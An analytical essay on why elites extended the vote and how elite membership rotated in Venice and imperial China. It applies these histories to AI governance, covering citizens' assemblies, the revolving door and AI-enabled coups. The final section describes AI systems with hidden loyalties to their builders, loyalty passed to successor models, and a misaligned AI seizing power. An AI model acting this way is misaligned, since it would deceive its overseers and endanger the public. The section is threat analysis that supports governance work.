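*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives the best-known economic explanation of why a ruling class would give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. It argues that the rich gave way because they feared revolution, and that they gave votes rather than money because nobody would have believed a promise of money.

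In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. At the start of each period, everyone learns whether the poor can revolt. The elite then either extends the vote, or keeps power and decides how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor. After seeing this decision, the poor choose whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy.

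A small example shows why the vote matters. Suppose the average income is 1, and 90% of people are poor and earn 0.5 each. The remaining 10% then earn 5.5 each. If a revolt would destroy 40% of output, the survivors' economy produces 0.6, which the poor share among themselves:

0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 each.

This is more than 0.5, so the poor would revolt whenever they could. The elite might offer transfers that raise each poor person's income to 0.7. That would be enough if it lasted. But suppose the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of five. In the other four years the elite has no reason to pay, so the poor should expect an average of

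(0.7 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.54.

The poor majority still does better by revolting. Even a sincere elite cannot change this by promising to keep paying, because it will face the same temptation to stop once the danger has passed. If the elite instead extends the vote, the poor majority can set taxes itself every year and keep its income at 0.7.

| Outcome | Average income of a poor person | Average income of a rich person |
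|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| Transfers in one year out of five | 0.54 | 5.14 |
| Revolt | 0.67 | 0 |
| Vote, with transfers every year | 0.70 | 3.70 |

The rich would prefer to pay the poor only in years when revolt threatens, but the poor will not accept that, so the rich extend the vote to avoid losing everything. The vote is a credible commitment, meaning a promise the rich cannot easily break later.

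The poor can therefore gain more from a weak threat of revolt than from a strong one. If the poor in the example could revolt in at least five years out of six, temporary transfers would average at least 0.67 and the poor would not need the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the 19th century, introduced a welfare state. Its workers were organised well enough to make continued payments believable. Anyone who wants the general formula for this threshold will need the correction to the article that Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted.

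The threat of revolt also disappears if a revolt would destroy too much output. If it would destroy 90%, the poor would get 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 each, much less than the 0.5 they already have. In this example, a revolt stops being worthwhile once it would destroy 55% of output, and from that point the elite has no need to offer anything.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away again. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that once people have votes and have formed parties, excluding them becomes difficult. Their solution depends on this assumption, because if the elite could cancel elections once unrest died down, the vote would be worth no more to the poor than a promise of transfers.

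Acemoglu and Robinson cite the timing as evidence. Income inequality in England and Wales rose from a Gini coefficient of 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same income, and 1 means one person has it all. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. But wages had started to catch up decades before most workers could vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to growing numbers of skilled workers. The timing is consistent with their theory but doesn't show how much of the change was due to the vote rather than a changing economy.

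### Did riots win the election of 1831?

The Swing riots allow a closer test because they happened between two general elections, in the summer of 1830 and the spring of 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. The bill had passed an earlier vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of seats the Whigs and their Radical allies won there in 1831. They adjusted for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform, its economy, and the influence of local patrons. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in that share, and the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby.

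They used two other methods because riots might have happened in places that were turning towards reform anyway. First, they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had at most one, and found that the riots raised the Whig share by about 14 points. Second, they used the spread of the unrest by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where it began. Constituencies a short journey from Sevenoaks had more riots because of their location, whatever their politics. With this method, they found that each riot raised the Whig share by 2.53 points.

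The Whig share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say their lowest estimate explains about half of this increase, although the share they calculate from it, 48.1%, is closer to two-fifths of the way. The highest estimate, multiplied by the average number of riots, would give a rise of 24 points, well above the actual rise of 13.7 points. The estimate based on distance from Sevenoaks is also the most fragile of the three, because distance is only a weak predictor of riots once the calculation includes latitude and longitude. The most reassuring result is that constituencies that later had riots had not voted differently from the others in the 1830 election.

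It is fairly safe to conclude that nearby riots frightened some voters and patrons into supporting reform, but harder to show that this is how the bill became law. In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck looked at how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and political advantage mattered, and violent urban unrest had some influence, but rural unrest had none. There is some evidence of a similar pattern elsewhere. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* summarises research by Aidt and a colleague on Africa, where riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

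The 1832 Act's small extension of the vote also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model badly. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the farm labourers who had rioted got nothing. In the model, such a small extension has no value as a commitment, because the poor are still a minority of voters. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. Such a reform responds to the threat of revolution by dividing the discontented, not by sharing power with the poorest of them. The extensions of 1867 and 1884 are better examples of the bargain in the model.

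### Elites with their own reasons

Other economists think existing voters may have gained from extending the vote even if people without it posed no threat. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that politicians compete for a small number of voters by handing out favours, such as jobs and pensions. When there are many voters, favours become too expensive, so politicians start to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Members of the elite who got few favours and lived in filthy, growing cities would therefore have been better off with more voters.

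This explanation is hard to apply to 1832 because the public works came much later. In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) note that redistribution and public health spending both took decades to begin. They look instead at what the Whigs did immediately, which was to limit the king's money and create police forces.

For more than a century, British landowners had refused to have professional police despite frequent riots, because they feared the Crown would use such a force against them. They preferred to keep order themselves as unpaid magistrates and volunteer cavalry. In 1831, the Whigs put all civil spending under Parliament's control. The Reform Act then reduced how many seats the Crown and its allies among the lords could fill. After both changes, taxpayers could trust their representatives to control a police force, and all major British towns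 had one within a few years. The Act even took votes from some poor men, whom landlords could easily influence, and the electorate shrank in a third of constituencies.

Cox and colleagues also counted mentions of riots and of parliamentary reform in newspapers from 1750 onwards. In the 80 years before the reform crisis, mentions of the two did not rise and fall together. Nearly a week of rioting in London in 1780 did not extend the vote. This counts against the theory that unrest brings reform. But it does not contradict Aidt and Franck's finding, because a threat may matter only when a party that already wants reform is in a position to win an election. The Whigs had favoured limited reform for years, and the later riots may have given them the majority they needed.

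The two accounts have opposite implications for ordinary people. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, reform gave the poor lasting power over the rich. In Cox and colleagues' account, the 1832 reform helped property owners trust the state with more force, which it could then use against the poor.

### Armies that needed everyone

Another possible source of power was military service. A state that wants millions of men to risk their lives may have to offer them something in return. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made the mass army possible in the 19th century by letting states move and supply far more soldiers. In the late 20th century, precise weapons fired from a distance made such armies less useful, and they shrank.

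Their study explains the size of armies, not the spread of the vote, so linking the two needs separate evidence. In Britain, only the 1918 extension fits well with the idea that states widened the vote because they needed soldiers. Parliament introduced conscription in 1916, when many of the men it called up had no vote, and removed the property test for men in 1918. Britain had a volunteer army during the extensions of 1832, 1867 and 1884. Prussia had conscription from 1814, but until 1918 it gave rich taxpayers' votes far more weight than those of the poor. War service also does not explain which women got the vote in 1918, since they had to be at least 30 and many munitions workers were younger. Needing soldiers may have made it harder for a state to refuse them the vote, but it did not by itself force the state to grant it.

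### The claim that AI removes this leverage

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* whether democracy might be a short exception in a long history of rule by the few. If industrial economies made democracy possible, automation might end it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful people currently invest in everyone else because they need them for an economy and an army. If AI does the work, they argue, power will depend on land, capital, resources and control of AI, and rulers will have little reason to keep their people healthy, educated or free. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments. A common explanation is that their rulers can live off the resource instead of taxing a productive population.

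The argument needs several premises, and each is open to challenge.

The argument assumes that ordinary people got their rights because rulers needed or feared them. Yet Parliament passed the Factory Acts when workers had few votes, and the Whigs had their own reasons for the 1832 reform. If rights came partly from the quarrels or beliefs of the powerful, those rights could survive a fall in the value of labour. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument, but most of the rival accounts also involve need. The Whigs needed taxpayers to trust and pay for the police, and the politicians Lizzeri and Persico describe needed votes from people who could already cast them. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need ordinary taxpayers' consent less.

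Another premise is that AI will replace most human work and that no new demand for labour will follow. Engels' pause is the obvious counterexample, because real wages were flat for a generation while machines spread and then grew faster than output. Sharp and colleagues also observe that employment has so far been fairly stable, which counts against any claim that the replacement is well under way. Drago and Laine themselves expect a shortage of robots to slow the change in physical work. But wages recovered after Engels' pause because the new mills needed people to run them. If AI systems can also do the jobs that new investment creates, building more capital need not raise wages. The threshing machine, which created no new skilled occupation, illustrates this risk. Caprettini and Voth describe horses, women and boys taking over the work of men with flails.

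The argument also requires AI to let a government put down a revolt without many willing soldiers or police. A strong objection is that armies shrank in the late 20th century and rich democracies ended conscription, yet their citizens kept the vote. Evidently people can keep political rights after the state stops needing them as soldiers. But soldiers in a small professional army can still refuse to fire on a crowd. Earlier reductions in the size of armies left this protection in place, whereas machines that obey whoever controls them would remove it.

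In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they can revolt, not because the rich need their labour. If AI cut the income of the poor from 0.5 to 0.1 while average income stayed at 1, revolt would become more attractive. Even a revolt that destroyed 90% of output would leave them slightly better off, with 0.11. Losing their jobs would therefore make people more dangerous to the elite, as long as a revolt could succeed and the rebels could run what they captured. The model assumes that revolts succeed. In the original example, if rebels who failed got nothing, a revolt would need at least a 75% chance of success to be worth more than an income of 0.5. Automated policing could easily push the chance below that. And if the owners of an AI system could disable it as they lost control, the rebels would capture very little.

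Rulers who no longer need their people will not necessarily neglect them. People already have the vote, which puts them in a much stronger position than the labourers of 1830, who had to win it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but think incentives win in the long run because states compete. Their example is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. By the same reasoning, a state that spent heavily on people it did not need could lose to one that spent the money on weapons. This is a serious argument about what happens over centuries, but it gives little indication of how fast a well-established democracy would decay.

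Optimists also reply that AI could make everyone so rich that bargaining power hardly matters. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the effects, but point out that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. People with no power have no way to object if the payments stop. In terms of the franchise model, abundance makes transfers cheaper for the elite but no more reliable. Others hope that AI will give people better ways to coordinate and avoid destructive competition. Drago and Laine would welcome this but doubt it will arrive before AI starts replacing workers. They propose first developing technologies that keep people economically useful and prevent any one group from monopolising AI.

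A last premise is that people will not stop the process in time. It matters most in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which describes how humans could lose influence without a sudden seizure of power. In the summary Jedlička gives in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), people would lose their roles in the economy, AI-made content would increasingly shape culture, and an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would leave little room for democratic participation. Each of these changes would make it harder to resist the others.

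Jedlička objects that this describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback in the scenario only makes things worse, whereas in earlier technological changes people also organised against what was happening to them. People also react to what they expect. Customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is about to fail, and people who believe AI will make them powerless may act well before it does. He therefore thinks social conflict could change the course of AI development before the technology has the predicted effects.

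The Swing riots support his view that resistance is likely. Labourers rose up within a generation of the machines' spread, most often where they had the fewest alternatives. But the riots are poor evidence that resistance succeeds. The government sent troops against the rioters, courts sentenced some of them to death, and other people got the vote. Their successors got another chance decades later because farms, factories and eventually the army still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who lose a first confrontation over AI might be in a weaker position at the next one.

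The timing of any bargain therefore matters. If workers' leverage will decline, a promise of future payments made while employers and governments still need workers resembles the transfers that arrive in only one year out of five. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, workers would do better to use their temporary leverage to gain a lasting share in decisions, which they can later use to protect the payments. A public fund that pays everyone a share of AI profits could replace some of the income that workers used to secure by bargaining, but the government could stop the payments unless the public had some control over the fund.

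## Rules for entering, rotating and leaving an elite

Winning the vote gave British workers a say in who governed them, but a small number of people still did the governing. Around 1900, three writers argued that a minority rules in every society. Gaetano Mosca thought a minority can rule a majority because it is organised, so a hundred people acting together will defeat a thousand who face them one at a time. Vilfredo Pareto thought ruling groups stay strong by admitting capable people from below and shedding incapable members, which he called the circulation of elites. A group that stops doing this builds up able enemies outside and eventually falls. Robert Michels studied Germany's Social Democratic Party, which preached equality, and found that its leaders had become very hard to remove. They knew the rules, ran the party's newspapers and funds, and depended on their posts for a living,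 while most members were happy to leave the work to them.

Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, but it has exceptions. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues described an American printers' union whose members regularly voted one party out of office and the other in. Rules about who gets into an elite and who has to leave can therefore make a difference. Economists have measured what happened when medieval Venice and imperial China changed theirs.

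### Venice opens its ruling council, then closes it

In the 12th century, a voyage from Venice to Constantinople could more than double the money invested in it, but few people could afford a cargo. The commenda, which Venetians called the colleganza, let poorer merchants take part. An investor who stayed at home supplied the goods or cash. A travelling merchant sold the goods abroad, bought others and brought them back. The investor usually took three-quarters of the profit and bore any loss, while the traveller took the other quarter. In 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople on these terms. If he doubled the money, he would keep 75 pounds without having put in any of his own. By 1207 he held public office there and was financing other men's voyages.

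Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014) that trade made enough men like Stagnario rich to restrain the doge, Venice's ruler. Between 810 and 1032, every doge was related to another doge, and most came from three dynasties. After a revolt, a silk merchant became doge in 1032, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors and had to accept the decisions of two judges. In 1172 a mob killed a doge whose fleet had come home in disarray, and the leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Each new doge swore a public oath listing things he could not do, and the council added to the list at every election. The merchants also reduced the popular assembly's part in choosing the doge, so they gained power over poorer Venetians as well as their ruler.

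For about a century, families moved in and out of the council as their fortunes changed. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from membership lists of 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even the Falier, who had produced two doges, fell from sixth to 17th.

Between 1286 and 1296 the council rejected four motions that would have given established families permanent control, but it passed one in February 1297. Anyone who had sat on the council in the previous four years could now return with 12 votes from a committee of 40, which the older families controlled. Newcomers faced much greater obstacles. Under further laws, from 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had.

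The council more than doubled in size while it was closing, from an average of 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. Puga and Trefler think the council admitted them because they were rich enough to lead a revolt if it kept them out. Opponents attempted revolts in 1300 and 1310, though historians disagree about whether the closure was their main grievance. The nobles responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secret security body that later had its own police.

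Puga and Trefler's model explains why the closure came when it did. Council members control the state's forces, so each has more fighting strength than an outsider. Suppose a member is as strong as three outsiders and 45% of the population hope to enter. Those outsiders would win a revolt if members made up 10% of the population, but not if they made up 15%. Trade opened the council to new men, but it also enlarged the group of very rich families until they were strong enough to stop admitting others.

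The nobles then reserved the best trade routes for themselves. In the 1320s the state took over the galleys that carried silk and spices and auctioned their use only to nobles. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler checked the effect by counting commoners in the surviving colleganza contracts. They defined commoners as merchants with no family member in the council from 1261 on.

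| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 30 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 22 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 1 | 3% |

No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, so the table cannot show when the decline began. Different notaries may also have served different kinds of customer. One notary worked both before and after the law, and commoners appear in seven of his 44 earlier contracts but only one of his 34 later ones, compared with about five at the earlier rate. The exclusion looks real, but the best evidence for it is a handful of documents. Commoners also continued to trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

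Venice's nobles ruled until 1797, after buying off their strongest challengers and policing the rest, although Pareto's theory suggests that such a closed group should have fallen. The Great Council more than doubled in size while it was closing, so size is a poor measure of openness. The same applies to AI, where the number of organisations with access to Anthropic's most restricted model roughly doubled between April and June 2026. Turnover is a better measure. Before the closure, about 1.2% of families left the council each year, and afterwards 0.14% did. For AI, the equivalent would be how many approved organisations are new since the last list, and how many have been removed.

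### China ends its examination

Imperial China chose its officials by examination. The first stage took place in each prefecture, a district made up of several counties, twice every three years. A man who passed joined the gentry, which freed him from taxes and corporal punishment and let him earn money from teaching and local administration. Two higher stages led to government posts. Men of any age could try as often as they liked, and clerks copied the essays so examiners would not recognise the handwriting. But preparation was expensive. By one estimate, a family needed about 1.5 acres of land to support a candidate, and only 30–40% of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for promising boys from poorer homes.

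The government set a quota of exam passes for each county, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20, and gave each prefecture some extra places. The quotas barely changed after 1724, apart from a revision during and after the Taiping civil war of the 1850s and 1860s, so a man's chances depended partly on how many people lived in his district. At least two million candidates competed for about 30,000 places in each round, a pass rate of at most 1.5%. If luck alone had decided, a man who tried ten times over about 14 years would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of passing. That was enough to keep families investing in the exam instead of looking for another way to raise their status.

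In January 1904 the Qing court agreed to phase out the civil service exam over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers credited the victory to Japanese schools. On 2 September 1905 the court abolished the exam at once. The new system favoured people who had studied abroad, which the existing gentry could afford but most commoners could not.

Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, asked whether abolishing the civil service exams helped bring down the dynasty in 1911. If lost hope created revolutionaries, their numbers should have risen most where quotas per head had been highest. In the 2015 working-paper version, Bai and Jia traced 1,277 members of revolutionary groups to their home prefectures and compared 262 prefectures before and after the abolition. A prefecture with about twice the quota per head of another saw its yearly chance of producing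 a revolutionary rise by about 7.7 percentage points more, against an average of 16%. It was also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, against an average of 15%.

Before 1905, revolutionary activity had not grown faster in high-quota prefectures. People there were also no more likely to join the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, whose members were mostly landless peasants with no stake in the exam. This suggests that these prefectures were not simply more rebellious. The timing of the increase is harder to interpret because the largest revolutionary group formally began in August 1905, only weeks before the exam was abolished. Some of the increase might reflect where the new organisation found its recruits. Bai and Jia found that quotas mattered only for those who joined after 2 September, but they had just two earlier months for comparison. For the 1911 result, they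 had no earlier period to compare.

The explanation that abolishing the exam hurt men who had hoped to rise through it fits the limited evidence about the revolutionaries. The median age in their largest group was 24, also the average age of men who held the first degree. The exam may have restrained existing elites too, since a degree-holder who hoped for a higher degree had a reason to behave. *The Making of Bad Gentry* connects the exam's abolition with worse local government and protests against local elites.

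### Will AI create frustrated would-be elites?

Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in the history of states, expects AI to produce a similar group. His theory of elite overproduction holds that a society becomes unstable when many more people seek high positions than can hold them. Poor people's discontent rarely overthrows a government unless someone organises it, and disappointed members of the educated class, whom he calls counter-elites, have the skills and connections to organise it. In a 2023 essay he argued that AI would be more destabilising than earlier automation because it threatens people with advanced degrees, and he predicted a huge shock within about a decade.

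Turchin thought American law graduates were the most dangerous group. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries had split into two clusters, with about a quarter of graduates near $190,000, half near $60,000 and hardly any in between. Many had borrowed $160,000 or more. He also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

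These figures show that the profession is crowded, but not that crowding makes lawyers revolt. Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, but so were many people who served the governments they overthrew. A fair test would compare the lawyers who rebelled with those who did not. The Goldman Sachs figure concerns tasks, not jobs, and cheaper legal work might attract more clients. Turchin also claims that such societies usually end up in revolution or civil war, but he cites a historical databank as a whole rather than any particular analysis.

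A reader of the essay objected that the United States has neither a large generation of angry young people nor a revolutionary vision of the future. Turchin agreed that the number of people at the most "dangerous" age was falling, but said this was not the most important driver. The reader also quoted Jack Goldstone, whose research on revolutions Turchin relies on. Goldstone had come to think he had understated the role of ideology, since people will not take the risks of revolution without a shared story of injustice.

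China's experience supports part of Turchin's theory. At least 98% of candidates failed the exam in every round, and Hong Xiuquan, who failed it repeatedly, led the Taiping rebels. Yet candidates had failed at this rate for centuries, and most of them just tried again. The increase that Bai and Jia measured came when the government abolished the exam and candidates could no longer retake it. This suggests that a sudden loss of prospects is more dangerous than a large number of people failing to enter the elite.

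If junior hiring in the industries most exposed to AI kept falling until law firms stopped taking trainees, graduates who had already paid for their training would be in much the same position as Chinese candidates in 1905. Turchin suggested state-created jobs as one response. Professions could also open new routes before slowly closing the old ones. The Chinese court had planned a ten-year transition of this kind in 1904, although nobody can know whether it would have been calmer.

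### Choosing people by lot

A lottery gives everyone in the pool an equal chance, whereas examinations favour families that can pay for preparation, and elections favour people with money, connections or a talent for campaigning. In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens used lotteries to fill most of its public offices, including the Council of 500, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly.

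Each of Athens' ten tribes supplied 50 councillors, drawn by lot from male citizens over 30 for a one-year term. Before a man took his seat, officials checked that he was eligible. When he left, auditors examined his conduct and any citizen could accuse him. Nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Juries were also drawn by lot, and by the fourth century BC the Athenians used a stone slab with rows of slots for this. In public, an official put the candidates' name tickets in the slots and released black and white balls from a tube one at a time. A white ball admitted a whole row of candidates and a black ball sent a row home, so the official could not choose his friends.

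The Athenians still elected their generals, who could serve year after year, because they thought command required particular skill. They also excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from the draw. From 1268 Venice chose its doge through a series of lotteries and nominations, starting with 30 council members drawn by lot and ending with 41 electors. This made the result hard to fix, but only members of the Great Council could take part, so the process too shared power only within a limited group. Puga and Trefler think this restriction mattered more than the protection against fixing.

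Modern citizens' assemblies draw from the whole population. The organisers usually write to thousands of random addresses, then hold a second draw among the people who agree to take part, to pick a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and often education. The members spend several weekends questioning experts and campaigners, discussing the evidence in small groups and voting on recommendations. People who accept the invitation probably have more time and interest than those who ignore it, and the second draw can correct only for characteristics the organisers measure. The organisers also choose the question and most of the experts, so a government that appoints them keeps a good deal of influence.

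An assembly's effect depends largely on what the government has agreed to do with the result. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its 2004 assembly recommended. It did so, but the proposal failed because it got almost 58% of the vote and needed 60%. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change by about two to one the next year. France's president said in 2019 that he would pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and his government weakened others.

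### What assemblies on AI have decided

The assemblies held on AI so far have mostly given advice. The *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, organised by the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, brought together 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the center, the national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses for the project. The members made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control. The organisers call the report a "compass" for policymakers, who don't have to follow it.

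A larger European Union panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states covered AI along with other threats to democracy. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the panel made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission said would "inform" its work. This is a weak commitment, because the Commission could reject every recommendation and still claim to have met it.

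Other bodies have only proposed assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee asked again in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In Britain, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly. A permanent body could at least check how the government had responded to its earlier advice.

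Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens in the United States, serving two-year terms. The council would choose three AI "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a developer trains its model to follow. Developers, researchers and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A company could ignore the council's choices, but the federal government would then not buy its models for contracts that required one of the chosen constitutions.

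The threat of losing those contracts makes this stronger than a list of recommendations. Its weak point is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models. The agency would help prepare the council's three months of training, assess the candidates and call for changes when models improved, so citizens would depend on it for most of what they knew. The council would also decide only how models behave, not who may use them.

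### Staff who move between laboratories and government

Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and many who do have worked for the companies that build the models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Hiring from AI companies gives the government expertise it would struggle to find elsewhere, and moves in either direction are not evidence of misconduct. But an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to please it.

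Research on other industries suggests the concern is justified. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and his colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their income when the senator left office, which suggests clients had been paying for the connection as well as the expertise.

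American law restricts what former officials may do more than where they may work. They may never represent a company before the government in a specific case that they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old department for at least a year. But an official who had chosen the customers for GPT-5.6 Sol could generally join OpenAI straight away and advise it privately on how to deal with their old department. Preventing this would require a cooling-off rule that temporarily bans the job itself. A year might be enough for inside knowledge to go out of date, since new models appear every few months. The ban would deter some good candidates from government jobs, so the government might have to pay former officials during the ban.

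People who move from AI companies into government bring loyalties to their former employers and often own shares in them. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can grant waivers. Where only a few officials decide who gets access to a model, a waiver for one of them could affect many companies, so the government should publish each waiver and the reason for it.

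Term limits would address Michels's worry that people in office become impossible to replace, but they can also move power to people without such limits. Political scientists found that legislatures lost influence to governors in American states that limited how long legislators could serve. If officials who approved access to AI left every two years, they might come to depend on the laboratories' more experienced staff. Staggered terms, with a third of the officials leaving each year, would reduce this problem.

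A panel drawn by lot could hear complaints from organisations that officials had refused or cut off. A company would have little chance to win over the members in advance, because nobody would know who they were until the draw. Members would judge whether officials had applied the same rule to similar applicants, which doesn't require a specialist's understanding of software flaws. American jurors can already hear classified evidence without a security clearance, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it may seem. But the law would have to oblige officials to follow the panel's decision or justify their refusal in public, because otherwise the panel could only advise. The panel would also need a published rule to apply, which the White House's 2026 framework did not provide.

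## Checks on the few people who run an AI company or a government programme

Rules about who may join an elite, and for how long, work only if someone can enforce them. The last resort has usually been for soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a small group could use machines to do what it once needed people for.

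### How AI could reduce the need for helpers

Davidson and his colleagues worry mainly about heads of government, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. All of them already have a good deal of authority, but they exercise it through other people. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, resign or tell a journalist. An AI system trained to obey one leader would do none of these things. An institution that replaced its staff with such systems would lose this check, even if its formal rules stayed the same.

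The loyalty could also be hidden, so that an AI system appears to serve the agency that bought it while really serving someone at the company that built it. A company can supply the same model to many agencies at once, whereas a conspirator has to recruit human spies one at a time, and any of them may talk. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that such systems could pass the loyalty on to the later models they help to build.

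Exclusive access would make both problems harder to correct. If only a few people can use the best AI for strategy, persuasion or cybersecurity, nobody else can match them, and outsiders with weaker models may not be able to tell whether someone has tampered with a stronger one. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have the same capabilities.

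Present AI systems are a long way from replacing an army or a tax office. A group that used a model like Mythos to disrupt a government's computers would still need people to accept its orders afterwards. 80,000 Hours, which considers the danger serious, acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. But plotters already need few active helpers if everyone else does nothing. 80,000 Hours also points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of the way.

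People plotting to seize power with AI would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a plot would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, since the plotters would have few humans to help keep it under control. That risk should deter careful plotters, but careless ones might go ahead anyway, exposing everyone else to the danger of an AI takeover as well as a human coup.

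Power may also stay spread out without any special effort. If automated AI research speeds up progress less than some people expect, no developer will get far ahead of the others, and voters, journalists and rival companies will have reasons to resist anyone who tries to dominate them. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously and warns that efforts to prevent a coup could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of attempting one, and closer government supervision of AI companies might make it easier for officials to seize power.

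After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, some writers on AI governance thought a coup had become slightly more plausible, because fewer people could now cause serious disruption at a critical moment. They credited Anthropic with letting defenders repair their software before others had similar models. But they worried that a single company had decided which infrastructure deserved protection, using criteria that nobody outside it had agreed to. I find this second concern more convincing because it does not depend on a coup being possible.

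### A trading company with an army

A private company has acquired the powers of a state before. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. For its first 150 years it was mainly a trading firm with some fortified posts. Wars with France and quarrels with Indian rulers then led it to enlarge its garrisons. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, largely because one of his commanders had agreed to hold back, and the Company put that commander on the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces it had beaten, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Company used this revenue to pay for soldiers, who helped it secure more taxes. Its army grew from a few thousand troops in 1750 to roughly 200,000 by the early 19th century.

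The East India Company's internal controls suited a trading firm. Shareholders elected 24 directors in London, whose letters took about six months to reach Calcutta. Its officials in India made private fortunes, and a parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in gifts that Bengal's rulers and nobles had given them after the Battle of Plassey. The Company kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, which killed a large part of Bengal's population. By 1772 it was nearly bankrupt and asked the government for a loan, which gave Parliament the chance to set conditions.

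| Act | What Parliament changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Ministers could read the letters but could not overrule the directors |
| 1784 | Let a government Board of Control overrule the directors on war, taxes and administration | The directors kept the trade and most appointments |
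| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The Company kept its monopoly of trade with China |
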